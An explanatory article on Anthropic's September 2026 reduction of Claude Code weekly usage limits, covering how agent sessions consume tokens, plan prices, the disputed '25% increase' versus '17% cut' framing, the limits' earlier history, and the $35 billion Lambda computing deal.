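# Anthropic's September 2026 cut to Claude Code weekly limits, and its computing deals

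## What is Claude Code, and how do its usage limits work?

Claude Code is a programming tool from Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. Individuals and firms can pay for it through a monthly subscription, and in August 2026 every such subscription had two caps on each person's use, one over five hours and one over seven days. On 29 August Anthropic said that it would cut the seven-day cap by 17% on 14 September, leaving it 25% above its old standard level. Two days later the press reported that the company had signed a $35 billion computing deal with Lambda, a cloud company. The way Claude Code works partly explains why Anthropic was still rationing a popular product while buying computing on that scale.

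### Why a coding agent uses so many tokens

Claude Code is software that carries out programming tasks a developer describes in plain language. It reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands, and it works in a terminal, a code editor, a desktop app or a browser, according to Anthropic's *Overview* of the tool. Programmers call this kind of software an agent because it takes a series of actions towards a goal, whereas a chatbot would return a single answer. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a request to fix failing tests. The model runs the tests, reads the errors, finds and reads the relevant files, edits the code and runs the tests again. Larger jobs can take dozens of actions.

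Anthropic measures this work in tokens, the short words and pieces of longer words that make up a model's input and output. Chat also uses tokens, but far more slowly. The model keeps no memory between requests, so each request has to include the whole conversation, the project's standing instructions and any files the model has read. Each time the model uses a tool, the software sends another request with the result attached. Anthropic's *Models, usage, and limits in Claude Code* explains that after a debugging session in which Claude has read twenty files and made fifteen sets of edits, every later message includes all of that material.

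This adds up quickly. Suppose each request adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation. After *n* requests, the model has read 2,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in total. After 50 requests, that is 2.55 million tokens, even though the conversation is only 100,000 tokens long. By the same calculation, the total for a ten-turn chat that grows by 500 tokens a turn would be 27,500.

Two mechanisms soften the growth. Prompt caching stores the earlier text so that the model can reread it at a lower rate, and compaction replaces old conversation with a summary as it approaches the maximum length. Rereading still uses some allowance, however. Anthropic warns in its cost documentation that even a very short question at the end of a day-long session uses allowance for everything before it. After a break of more than an hour, a subscriber's cache expires and the model must process the full history again. Developers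 can also run several copies of Claude Code as a team, which uses about seven times as many tokens as a standard session when the copies work in planning mode. Anthropic tells administrators that one debugging session can use more than a day of chat does. It says Claude Code costs its enterprise customers an average of about $13 per developer per active day, or $150 to $250 a month.

Claude Code runs on compute, meaning the chips, power and data centres used to train and run AI models. Running a finished model to answer customers is called serving. Training new models and doing research also require compute. Contracted capacity is compute that a company has agreed to buy, whether or not it is running yet, while live capacity is installed, powered and usable today. A contract for a data centre that opens next year therefore doesn't help developers who are reaching their limits now. Anthropic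 said in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that the SpaceX deal and other recent ones allowed it to raise Claude Code's limits in May 2026.

### Plans and prices

The plan names here are from August 2026. On 30 October Anthropic renamed Max 5x as Max and Max 20x as Ultra, so its current help pages use the new names.

A single user could choose between Pro, which Anthropic's *What is the Pro plan?* lists at $20 a month, and two sizes of Max, at $100 and $200. Organisations with two to 150 members can buy the Team plan, which has Standard and Premium seats. The Team prices below are current and come from Anthropic's *What is the Team plan?*. Each member has a separate allowance, so one person's heavy use doesn't reduce what colleagues can use.

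Some Enterprise customers hold older seat-based contracts, which charge a flat fee per user that includes an allowance of use. Anthropic no longer sells these contracts and moves each customer off them at the next renewal, according to its *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*. Under newer, consumption-based contracts, the seat fee buys only access, and the customer pays for every token at the rates of the API, the interface through which developers and firms use Claude. Consumption-based seats have no usage limits, according to Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?*, though a customer's administrators can cap spending.

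| Plan (August 2026 name) | Price per user per month | Use per five-hour session, compared with Pro | Weekly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $20 | 1x | Yes |
| Max 5x | $100 | 5x | Yes |
| Max 20x | $200 | 20x | Yes |
| Team, Standard seat | $25, or $20 on annual billing | 1.25x | Yes |
| Team, Premium seat | $125, or $100 on annual billing | 6.25x | Yes |
| Enterprise, seat-based | Flat fee | Allowance depends on seat type | Yes |
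| Enterprise, consumption-based | Seat fee plus API rates for all use | No allowance and no cap | No |

The multipliers in the names Max 5x and Max 20x apply to each five-hour session. Anthropic's *About Claude's Max Plan Usage* describes the plans as offering 5 and 20 times "more usage per session than Pro". Anthropic said this meant at least 225 and 900 messages every five hours, for fairly short conversations with a less demanding model. It did not say that the weekly allowance grew in the same proportion. An older Anthropic price page, *How much does the Max plan cost?*, was less precise, offering 5 or 20 times more usage than Pro without the words "per session".

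The Max plans probably offered a much smaller multiple of Pro's usage per week than per session. When Anthropic announced weekly limits in July 2025, it estimated them in hours. *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31*, a blog post by Vonk (2026), reproduces the estimates. With Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, subscribers could expect 40 to 80 hours a week on Pro, 140 to 280 on Max 5x and 240 to 480 on Max 20x. The two Max plans therefore allowed 3.5 and 6 times Pro's weekly usage. On those figures, a Max 20x subscriber paid ten times the Pro price for twenty times the use in a session, but only six times the use in a week. Anthropic has since replaced the models these estimates describe and has not updated the figures, so the ratios may have changed by August 2026. Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* now lists five times Pro's usage "every five hours and every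 week", but this describes the renamed plan and doesn't establish what Max 5x included in August.

### The five-hour limit and the weekly limit

Under Anthropic's current rules, the period for the five-hour limit begins with a user's first message, and the allowance resets in full five hours later. A developer who sends a first message at 9:10 has a full allowance again at 14:10, regardless of how much of the first one they used. All earlier use clears at once rather than minute by minute, although Anthropic's technical documentation calls this a rolling window.

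Anthropic assigns each account a fixed day and time when its weekly limit resets. The reset time doesn't depend on when the subscription began or when the user starts work.

Every request counts against both limits. ccclub's *Claude Code limits, explained* (2026), a guide from the makers of an independent usage tracker, stresses that a burst of heavy work can use up the weekly allowance before the five-hour session resets. Suppose the weekly limit is 100 units, a full session is worth 15 (an invented ratio), and the weekly limit resets on Monday at 9:00. The user exhausts two sessions on Monday, three on Tuesday and one on Wednesday morning, for a total of 90 units. A new session opens on Wednesday afternoon, but after 10 more units the user reaches the weekly limit and Claude Code stops. The session has 5 units left that the user can't spend. Waiting five hours for another session doesn't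 help, because the block lasts until Monday at 9:00.

The five-hour limit restricts short bursts of intense use, while the weekly limit affects people who use Claude Code heavily day after day. A higher weekly limit would let the user in the example keep working into Thursday or Friday, but it wouldn't let them do any more in a single afternoon.

Both caps cover all of Anthropic's models, but some models use them up much faster. Opus, which Anthropic recommends for harder problems, uses several times more per turn than Sonnet, and Sonnet uses more than the small model, Haiku. Switching to a lighter model therefore makes the remaining allowance last longer, but doesn't restore access once the allowance has run out. An extra weekly limit can apply to a single family of models, and a user who reaches it can continue by switching to another family. Claude Code has had a message for this kind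 of limit on Opus, and the current Max and Ultra plans have a separate weekly limit for Fable, another of Anthropic's models.

Claude Code shares its usage allowance with the Claude chat apps and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, so long chats leave less for coding. In summer 2026, Anthropic temporarily raised the weekly limit by 50% for Claude Code alone and left the other products' limits unchanged. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* does not explain how a larger allowance for one product fits into a shared pool.

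### What happens at the cap

Claude shows a warning as a limit approaches. At the limit, Claude Code blocks further requests and displays the reset time with a message naming the limit, such as "You've hit your weekly limit" in Anthropic's *Error reference*. Anthropic recently began letting a response in progress finish its current step after the five-hour limit runs out, according to its *Use Claude Code with your Pro, Max, or Ultra plan*. This small amount of extra usage counts towards the weekly limit.

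The subscriber can then wait, or move up to a larger plan, whose limits apply at once. Another option is to turn on usage credits and pay API rates for further use until the credits run out or the subscriber reaches a monthly spending cap. Credits don't change when the limits reset, according to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*. On a subscription, the cache of earlier conversation lasts an hour, but once the user is drawing on credits it lasts five minutes by default, so a developer who takes a break of more than five minutes may have to pay to process the whole conversation again.

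Teams and seat-based Enterprise customers can also use credits if an administrator permits it. Like individuals, they pay a fixed price for usage up to the cap and pay by the token for any usage beyond it.

Users can also lose access, regardless of their plan, when Anthropic's service is at capacity across all users. Claude Code then shows a 529 "Overloaded" error, which doesn't count against a user's allowance and can affect one model while others keep working. Chat users instead see a message about "unexpected capacity constraints". According to Anthropic's *Troubleshoot Claude error messages*, the company regards these episodes as normal load management and doesn't post them on its public status page. A status page with no reported incidents is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic had spare compute.

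### Reading /usage, and the number it leaves out

A subscriber who types /usage into Claude Code sees a bar for each limit on the plan, with the percentage used and the time of the next reset. Below the bars, a breakdown shows where usage went over the last 24 hours or seven days. It flags habits, such as very long conversations, that each account for at least 10% of the total. The breakdown is approximate and covers only Claude Code sessions on that computer, so chatting with Claude on a phone may raise the bars without appearing in the breakdown. The screen also shows the price of the session's tokens at list rates, which subscribers can ignore because their subscription already covers them.

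Anthropic does not publish how many tokens a full bar represents. The Register's *Anthropic tweaks timed usage limits to discourage Claude demand during peak hours*, a news report from March 2026, made this complaint about the five-hour session, and ccclub checked the documentation in September and found no token quota for either window. A practical argument against publishing a single number is that it could mislead, because a million tokens can require very different amounts of compute depending on the model and how much of the text comes from the cache.

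Subscribers can see how fast they are using their allowance but not how large it is. When Anthropic announces a change of 25% or 50%, only Anthropic knows the amount being changed. The amount of work the allowance covers can also change while the limits stay the same, because a new model, or a setting that makes a model reason for longer, uses up the allowance at a different rate.

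## What exactly changed on 14 September 2026?

On 14 September 2026, the weekly limit in Claude Code fell by a sixth on every plan that has one. Subscription prices and the five-hour limit did not change. Anthropic had announced the change sixteen days earlier as an increase, which was accurate only relative to the limit in force before May. The new limit was a quarter higher than that one.

### The announcement

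Anthropic announced the change on Saturday 29 August in two posts from ClaudeDevs, its account for developers on the social network X. Reece (2026), a blogger, copied out both the same day. In the first, Anthropic said that from 14 September it was "permanently raising standard weekly limits in Claude Code by 25%" for the Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans, and that the current 50% increase would stay in place until then. In the second, it added that, compared with that day's limits, "this works out to a 17% reduction". It also promised changes that would make subscribers feel they were getting more from Claude and give them more visibility and control over their usage. Anthropic's stated reason was that it had evaluated how much Claude Code capacity it could sustainably provide (Saini, 2026, *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*).

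The same plans had received the temporary increase over the summer. Free plans and consumption-based Enterprise seats were outside both arrangements.

The first post also extended the promotion. Anthropic had been due to end the 50% increase two days later, at 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on 31 August, after which weekly limits would "return to their standard levels". Subscribers instead kept the full increase for another 13 days and then lost half of it.

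Each account's week resets at its own fixed time, so a subscriber whose week began on Thursday 10 September could already have exceeded the new limit by Monday the 14th. Anthropic did not say in either post whether such a subscriber would lose access at once or keep the old limit until the next reset.

Some smaller changes make the effect harder to measure. *Claude Code's September Rate Limit Change Is a Cut*, a blog post by the software company MindStudio, reports that Anthropic had stopped counting Claude Code's background checks in auto mode toward usage limits. In auto mode, software decides which actions need the user's approval. The same allowance now covers slightly more coding in that mode. King of Computer Media's *Anthropic officially announced a permanent 25% increase in Claude Code quotas* (2026) also says that Anthropic would remove the separate weekly limit on its Fable model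 on 14 September. This remains unconfirmed because neither of Anthropic's two posts mentions it.

### Two baselines

Set the standard limit at 100 units a week. The promotional limit was then 150, and the new one is 125.

- Against the standard limit, the change is (125 − 100) / 100 = +25%.
- Against the promotional limit, it is (125 − 150) / 150 = −16.7%, which Anthropic rounded to 17%.

The new limit of 125 units is halfway between the other two, 25 units from each. The percentages differ only because 25 is a larger share of 100 than of 150. If Anthropic had let the promotion lapse, the limit would have fallen 33.3%, from 150 to 100.

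Each plan has its own standard limit, so 125 units on Max is much more work than 125 units on Pro. Anthropic's old estimates in hours give a rough idea of the scale. If 40 to 80 hours a week with Sonnet still described the standard limit on Pro, the promotion would have raised it to between 60 and 120 hours, and the new limit would be 50 to 100. For Max 20x, the same calculation gives 360 to 720 hours under the promotion and 300 to 600 afterwards. (A week has only 168 hours, so these totals assume several sessions running at once.)

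A lower limit only affects subscribers who would otherwise have exceeded it. The table shows how much work a subscriber could complete under each limit, for different amounts they wanted to do.

| Units wanted per week | Standard limit (100) | Promotional limit (150) | New limit (125) | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 120 | 100 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| 135 | 100 | 135 | 125 | −10 |
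| 150 | 100 | 150 | 125 | −25 |
| 200 | 100 | 150 | 125 | −25 |

Someone who used 120 units a week during the summer lost nothing on 14 September, though a return to the standard limit would have taken away 20 units. Someone who used all 150 lost 25. If they spread their use evenly over the week, they would now run out after five days and 20 hours, then wait 28 hours for the reset.

Subscribers could work out which group they were in without knowing the size of a unit. The new limit is 83.3% of the promotional one, so anyone whose weekly bar in /usage regularly finished below 83% before 14 September could do the same work within the new limit. That work now fills 1.2 times as much of the bar, so a week that used to end at 70% ends at 84%.

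MindStudio expects light and moderate users to notice little. That follows because the cut affects only subscribers who were using more than 125 units. Anthropic has not published how many were, so the share affected is unknown.

For subscribers who use their full allowance every week, the cut works like a price rise. *Claude Code : ses limites hebdomadaires actuelles réduites de 17 %*, a report in the French trade publication Le Monde Informatique, cautions that it was not strictly a 25% price increase. The same fee now buys 125 units instead of 150, so each unit costs 20% more than before the cut, but still 20% less than under the standard limit. Le Monde Informatique points out that a team that had planned its work around the summer allowance would have to use less, accept more interruptions or buy extra capacity.

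### The cut came before the Lambda news

Anthropic announced the cut on Saturday 29 August, two days before the press reported its $35 billion deal with Lambda on Monday 31 August. The new limit took effect on Monday 14 September.

The mistake is easy to make because the Lambda news came before the cut took effect. Some coverage also appeared only afterwards, such as Le Monde Informatique's report on 16 September. Sources differ by a day on the date of the announcement. MindStudio gives 30 August, and King of Computer Media, a Taiwanese site, wrote on 30 August that Anthropic had announced the change "today". X dates the post 29 August, and Saini's article about it appeared at 17:45 UTC that day, when it was already 30 August in Taiwan.

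The date of a press report doesn't show when Anthropic and Lambda signed the contract, however. None of this coverage of the limits gives the signing date, which could have been before or after 29 August. The companies had presumably spent some time negotiating a contract of that size, so the people who settled on 125 may well have known that more compute was coming. The public dates don't show whether that affected their decision.

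### Did Anthropic delete a first version?

There are two accounts of how the 17% figure came out. In one, Anthropic announced only a rise, deleted the post and then published a clarified version that admitted the cut. *Claude Code’s ‘25% Bigger’ Weekly Limits Are a 17% Cut* (2026), a post on The AI Downside, a blog that collects complaints about AI, gives this account and cites the technology news site BleepingComputer for the deletion. MindStudio also says the announcement was posted, taken down and posted again.

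The other account is *The Raise That Is a Cut* (paddo, 2026), a blog post written on 4 September in direct response to the first. Paddo checked the thread and found the original post still online, with the 17% sentence in the thread's second post. Both posts were timestamped to the same minute. By this account, Anthropic published both figures together, so there was no correction.

Readers can check some of the timing independently. X encodes the time of posting in each post's ID number, and the ID in the link that Reece and Saini both give corresponds to 16:47 UTC on 29 August. Saini's article, which already included the 17% figure, appeared 58 minutes later. Together with the matching timestamps that paddo reports, this makes it very unlikely that Anthropic added to the surviving first post only after criticism forced it to.

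The thread that paddo later examined doesn't rule out an earlier post. Anthropic could have published a first version before 16:47, deleted it, and then put up the surviving thread. Both accounts would then be partly right.

Three accounts report a deletion, but all three may be repeating one report. *Anthropic's "increase" feels like a downgrade with better PR*, a commentary from 29 August by claudenews (2026), mentions a "deleted thread", but the only source it links to is the BleepingComputer article that The AI Downside also relies on. MindStudio names no source. Because claudenews was writing on the day of the announcement, the story wasn't a later invention. A screenshot of the deleted post would settle the question, but neither claudenews nor MindStudio provides one. Notebookcheck's *Anthropic announces a 25% increase to Claude Code limits*, a news report from 29 August that the site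 updated the next day, describes the main post and the reply but doesn't mention a deletion. This is weak evidence against one, because the reporter may have arrived after it happened.

It remains unclear whether there was an earlier version without the 17%, which matters mostly for judging Anthropic's candour. If there was, the company disclosed the cut only when it revised the text. If paddo is right, it disclosed the cut from the start, but in the less prominent of two posts.

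### Was "raising" misleading?

Nobody disputes the figures, but critics complain that Anthropic put the flattering one first and that many people would have seen only that one. The 17% figure was in a reply, and X users can share a post without the replies beneath it. The first post had 5.4 million views by the time paddo wrote about it.

X users added a Community Note to the first post, warning that the change was a reduction from current limits. Users write and rate these notes to add context to posts, and X displays one only when raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The note is therefore fairly good evidence that a range of people thought the first post, read alone, left out something important.

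Some commenters on the forum Hacker News went further and called the announcement a lie. paddo disagrees, arguing that a lie requires a false statement and the thread contains none. The first post also refers to "standard" limits and mentions the current 50% increase, so a careful reader could work out the fall without the second post. Anthropic had told subscribers in its published terms to expect a return to 100, so 125 was better than what it had committed to.

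But "raising" normally describes a change from what people have now, and no subscriber's limit went up on 14 September. The limit Anthropic was raising had not applied to anyone since 12 May. Subscribers also had some reason to hope for better terms. On 18 August, as Vonk reports, Anthropic had said it hoped to make the 50% increase permanent, though it warned in the same announcement that capacity might be tight in the coming weeks. When a post eleven days later began with a promise of a permanent rise, readers could easily think Anthropic was making that increase permanent.

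The wording confused even people who read all of it. Reece quoted both posts in full and still needed several readings to conclude that the change was bad news. Saini explained the 17% reduction correctly in the article, but the headline included only Anthropic's 25% increase in limits.

The thread as a whole was honest, but the first post was misleading on its own, and Anthropic could have expected many people to see only that post. It could easily have avoided the problem. For example, paddo suggests opening with the end of the 50% increase, then saying that Anthropic would keep half of it permanently and that subscribers would have 17% less than they had that day.

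## How did the limits reach their summer level?

The 150-unit limit that subscribers lost in September 2026 had applied for only four months. Before August 2025, Claude Code had a five-hour limit but no weekly one. Anthropic tightened its limits over the following months, then began loosening them in May 2026. It attributed most of these decisions to demand or to its supply of compute.

### Weekly limits begin in August 2025

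Anthropic announced weekly limits on 28 July 2025 and introduced them on 28 August. In the announcement, copied out by Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, the company estimated that the limits would apply to less than 5% of subscribers. It said that some people were running Claude Code in the background day and night, and that one had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the models on a $200 plan. In a statement to the technology news site VentureBeat, it also blamed people who shared accounts or resold access.

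The five-hour limit had done little to restrain people like these, because a week has room for 33 full sessions.

Anthropic emailed subscribers on each plan an estimate of how much use the new limit allowed. *Kahn v Anthropic PBC* (2026), a lawsuit over how the company marketed its Max plans, compares these emails. For Opus, the more expensive model, the emails gave estimates of 15 to 35 hours a week on Max 5x and 24 to 40 on Max 20x. Max 20x, at $200, therefore included only 1.1 to 1.6 times as much Opus as Max 5x, at $100. Subscribers who saw only one of the emails could not make this comparison.

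Anthropic has never updated the 5% estimate, as Vonk points out, so it says little about how many people the September 2026 cut affected.

### Peak hours, March 2026

Anthropic began to vary its usage limits by time of day in March 2026. From 13 to 28 March it doubled five-hour limits outside the weekday peak, which it defined as 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time. The extra use didn't count towards weekly limits, according to Anthropic (2026). The higher limits gave people a reason to move their work to quieter hours.

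On 26 March, with that offer still running, Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, announced on X that free, Pro and Max users would now go through their five-hour limits faster during those six peak hours, "to manage growing demand for Claude". MacRumors' *Claude Code Users Report Rapid Rate Limit Drain, Suspect Bug* (2026) includes his full statement. About 7% of users would reach session limits they wouldn't have reached before. Pro subscribers were the most affected, while the figure for Max 20x was around 2%, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported.

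Weekly limits stayed the same, and Shihipar advised people with heavy background jobs to run them off-peak. This suggests that Anthropic struggled more with the number of simultaneous requests at peak hours than with the weekly total. The AI Economy's *Anthropic’s Demand Problem Is a Good Problem—Until It Isn’t* (2026) compares the policy to a power company asking residents to conserve electricity to avoid blackouts. The newsletter attributes the demand partly to new products and a Super Bowl ad campaign, and partly to people who signed up after Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, made a deal with the Pentagon.

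The policy doesn't account for everything users noticed that month. Complaints began on 23 March, three days before the announcement, and one Max 20x subscriber reported going from 21% to 100% of a limit on a single prompt. Anthropic later admitted to a bug that drained limits too quickly, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*. But it shipped that bug on 26 March, so the earliest complaints need another explanation. Anthropic reset everyone's usage on 23 April. Subscribers see only a percentage, so they can't easily tell a lower limit from a bug that drains it too quickly.

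### The April test on the Pro plan

Late on 21 April, Anthropic's pricing pages began to show Claude Code as unavailable on the $20 Pro plan, Zitron (2026) reported that day in *Anthropic (Briefly) Removes Claude Code From $20-A-Month "Pro" Subscription Plan*. Amol Avasare, Anthropic's head of growth, called it a small test on about 2% of new sign-ups and said existing subscribers would keep their access. Avasare said Anthropic was running the test because usage patterns had "changed fundamentally" since it designed the plans.

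The 2% figure didn't seem to match Anthropic's public pages. Every visitor to the pricing page saw Pro without Claude Code, and Anthropic had also retitled a support article so that it mentioned only Max, as The Decoder reported. Willison didn't believe the figure. Perhaps only 2% of new customers would have lost Claude Code even though the public pages changed for everybody, but that would be an odd way to run a small test. Anthropic reversed the change within hours.

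The test changed no subscriber's limit, but it suggests that Anthropic was considering whether a $20 plan could include a coding agent at all. Three days later, the company told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure, "particularly at peak hours", and that compute was a constraint across the industry.

### Two increases in May

On 6 May Anthropic permanently doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on the Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans but left weekly limits unchanged. It also stopped reducing Claude Code limits for Pro and Max during peak hours. Anthropic attributed both changes to new compute, mainly from a deal with SpaceX.

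A week later, on 13 May, Anthropic raised the weekly limit by 50%, this time as a temporary promotion. It gave no reason for the promotion on its help page. Vonk's explanation for making it temporary is that a company has to honour a permanent increase even on its busiest day, but can choose when a promotion ends. On this view, Anthropic had the capacity to support the five-hour increase permanently, but no comparable capacity for the weekly one. That fits the order of events, but a company might equally run a temporary offer to win customers or to find out how much they would use.

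### How many full sessions fit in a week?

In May, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limit, so each full session took a larger share of the weekly limit. It also raised the weekly limit that month, which made that share smaller again.

The figures below are illustrative. Karl Kahn, the plaintiff in the Max lawsuit, alleges that one fully used session on Max 20x "could burn" 15% of the weekly allowance, and the table assumes that this was the ratio before May. As before, the standard weekly limit is 100 units. The last column shows how long a subscriber could work before reaching the weekly limit, at a pace that uses up each session's allowance just as the session ends.

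| Period | Units in a full session | Weekly limit | Share of the week per session | Full sessions per week | Hours at full pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 6 May | 15 | 100 | 15% | 6.7 | 33 |
| 6 to 12 May | 30 | 100 | 30% | 3.3 | 17 |
| 13 May to 13 September | 30 | 150 | 20% | 5 | 25 |
| From 14 September | 30 | 125 | 24% | 4.2 | 21 |

In the week between the two changes, someone working at full pace could have used up the weekly allowance in about two working days. They would have done the same amount of work as before, but sooner. This may be why Anthropic raised the weekly limit so soon afterwards, though it didn't say so.

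The weekly allowance was a quarter larger in late September than in April, even though it covered about four full sessions instead of nearly seven, because each session was twice as large. A subscriber who compared only the number of sessions might wrongly conclude that the allowance had shrunk by more than a third.

Kahn's 15% is a weak basis for the table because the complaint places the observation only within weeks of an upgrade on 21 April. Kahn may have made it after the sessions had doubled. If it dates from the week of 6 May, every share in the table should be halved and every session count doubled, giving 10 full sessions a week during the promotion and 8.3 from September. The number of sessions falls by one sixth in September either way.

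The weekly limit matters less on smaller plans. If Max 20x still allowed 20 times Pro's usage per session but only six times per week, a full Pro session would have used 4.5% of the weekly limit before May and 7.2% from September. A Pro subscriber could then work at full pace for 69 hours before reaching the September limit, compared with 21 hours on Max 20x. Most Pro users who hit a limit would have hit the five-hour one, and the September cut would have mainly affected $200 plan subscribers.

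### Fable 5 goes on and off the meter

That summer, Anthropic backed away from two plans to charge subscribers by the token. One was separate billing for automated use, which it had scheduled for 15 June and then cancelled, according to *Anthropic Reverses Agent SDK Pay-As-You-Go Plan* (2026). The other concerned Fable 5, then the company's most powerful public model.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it included the model in paid plans only until 22 June. After that, subscribers would have to buy usage credits to use it, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. According to AI Directory, Anthropic said it would try to restore the model to subscriptions later. US export restrictions interrupted access within days of the launch. The model came back at the start of July, and Anthropic postponed the move to credits until the end of 7 July.

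Anthropic didn't keep to that date either. Shihipar had said that Fable 5 would return to standard plans when "capacity allows", but gave no timetable. Subscribers objected, and late on 7 July, Pacific time, Anthropic gave them until 12 July, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). On 12 July it extended both Fable 5 access and the 50% increase in Claude Code's weekly limit to 19 July, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces. In the meantime, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly limit on Fable 5.

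Anthropic made its final decision on 18 July. From 20 July, Max and Team Premium included Fable 5 as standard, at 50% of limits, while Pro and Team Standard subscribers had to pay for it with usage credits. Anthropic had earlier planned to move every subscriber to credits (Jha, 2026, *Claude Fable 5 access changes from July 20*), and it dropped that plan only for subscribers on the more expensive tiers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* still lists the same division for later versions of the model.

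Pro and Team Standard subscribers received a one-time credit of $100, which buys 10 million input tokens or 2 million output tokens at list prices. Without caching, the 2.55 million input tokens in the 50-request coding session worked out earlier would cost about $25, so the credit would cover the input for just under four such sessions. With caching, it would cover more.

Anthropic explained the repeated changes by saying that demand for Fable had been "challenging to predict" and that it had extended access as it secured more capacity (quoted in Enterprise DNA, 2026). Outside observers gave more weight to competition. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of similar ability, and on 12 July it temporarily removed the five-hour limit from several of its plans. In *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, Willison (2026) argued that this made Anthropic's plan untenable, because few people would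 pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without the company's best model.

Both explanations are probably right. Extra capacity would have allowed Anthropic to keep Fable 5 in the plans, and a rival offering something similar with fewer restrictions would have put pressure on it to do so. But the evidence for competition is mostly the timing, since Anthropic didn't mention OpenAI in the passages quoted. Willison also wondered whether the company would have to scale back training to free up chips for serving the model.

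### The promotion's five end dates

Accounts of the 50% promotion give different planned end dates because Anthropic kept moving the date. It edited the same help page each time, so each version shows only one date. Archived copies of that page and Anthropic's posts on X give the full sequence.

| Date of announcement | Last day of the promotion | Days added | Source for the end date |
|---|---|---|---|
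| 13 May | 13 July | – | Anthropic's launch post, quoted by paddo |
| 12 July | 19 July | 6 | Anthropic's post, copied by Willison |
| 18 July | 19 August | 31 | Help page of that date, from Anthropic |
| 18 August | 31 August | 12 | Later copy of the help page, from Anthropic |
| 29 August | 13 September | 13 | Anthropic's post, copied by Reece |

The 19 July date also appears in Anthropic's *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026), an earlier version of the help page. The 18 July date for the next extension is the one on the page, and Anthropic may have announced the extension elsewhere slightly earlier.

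There were therefore four extensions, as Notebookcheck counted. Vonk had already called the August extension the fourth, but the dates in the same article show only three by then. Paddo's list leaves out the extension to 19 August. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* said that the increase would end on 20 July and that regular limits would drop by a third. This would have been correct if Anthropic had not extended the increase to 19 August.

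Anthropic announced each extension only a day or two before the promotion was due to expire. A team planning the following week's work couldn't know whether it would have 150 units or 100, though by August it had good reason to guess 150.

Paddo argues that the Fable 5 dispute explains why Anthropic didn't let the promotion lapse in July, and that extending it again was each time easier than arguing about ending it. Anthropic has not confirmed this, but the dates partly support it. The longest extension, 31 days, came on the same day as the final decision on Fable 5. Without that extension, Pro subscribers would have lost Fable 5 from their plan and a third of their weekly Claude Code limit on the same night.

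The extension of 18 August was different because it came with the hope of a permanent increase and the warning about tight capacity. In Vonk's paraphrase, Anthropic attributed the warning to strong demand for its models. IT之家's *Anthropic 延长 Claude Code 每周使用额度 50% 加成至 8 月 31 日* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, says Anthropic was "exploring" a permanent increase but omits the warning. Neither wording amounts to a promise, and people who read only the second account would have missed the main reason to doubt that the full 50% would last. Vonk noticed the warning and decided on 23 August to keep essential weekly jobs within the standard limit and use the extra allowance only for work that could wait.

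## What did Anthropic buy from Lambda, and when can it be used?

Anthropic bought six years of access to a data centre that was still under construction. Lambda will run Nvidia chips there for Anthropic for a reported $35 billion. The developer expects the site to get its first power in early 2027, so the deal provided no usable computing capacity on 14 September 2026, when Anthropic cut Claude Code's weekly limit.

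### Four companies and one site

The site, Beacon Point, is in Nueces County, Texas. Hut 8, a bitcoin miner and data centre builder, is developing it and reportedly leases it to the chip designer Nvidia. Lambda will pay Nvidia an undisclosed amount for access, install chips bought from Nvidia, and sell the computing to Anthropic. The Energy Mag's *Anthropic’s $35B Lambda Deal* describes this arrangement and puts Anthropic's share of the capacity at about 350 megawatts. Companies usually give a data centre's size in megawatts because its power supply limits how many chips it can run.

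Hut 8 has signed two leases for Beacon Point with the same tenant, in May and July 2026. Each covers 352 megawatts for 15 years and is worth $9.8 billion in rent. The Energy Mag warns against adding these sums to Anthropic's $35 billion. Some of what Anthropic pays Lambda will presumably reach Hut 8 as rent through Nvidia, so a combined total would count that money twice.

Anthropic also has a partnership at a separate Hut 8 site, River Bend in Louisiana. The cloud company Fluidstack has leased 245 megawatts there, with financial backing from Google. Hut 8 expects to start delivering that capacity in the second quarter of 2027.

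### Who has confirmed the deal?

The Wall Street Journal first reported the deal on 31 August, citing unnamed people familiar with it. Reuters then cited its own unnamed source for the price and the Texas site, in a report that CNA republished as *Anthropic signs US$35 billion cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda, source says* (2026). AFP also had an unnamed source for the six-year agreement, according to eNCA's *Anthropic signs $35B computing deal with startup backed by Nvidia* (2026). The two agencies may have spoken to the same person. None of the companies had commented publicly by 2 September, according to w.media's *Anthropic strikes US$ 35 billion cloud deal with Lambda* (2026).

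Better evidence came on 26 October, when Anthropic published its S-1, the filing a company makes with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Jeremy Kahn (2026) reported for Fortune that Anthropic's cloud commitments included deals with Lambda and with Nscale, a London cloud company.

The Fortune report doesn't give a price for either deal, but its totals are roughly consistent with press reports of $35 billion for Lambda and $45 billion for Nscale. Anthropic had committed at least $475 billion to cloud suppliers, including at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft. That leaves about $85 billion for everyone else, and the two reported prices would account for $80 billion of it. Both of Fortune's totals are minimums, though, and the remainder may include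 other suppliers.

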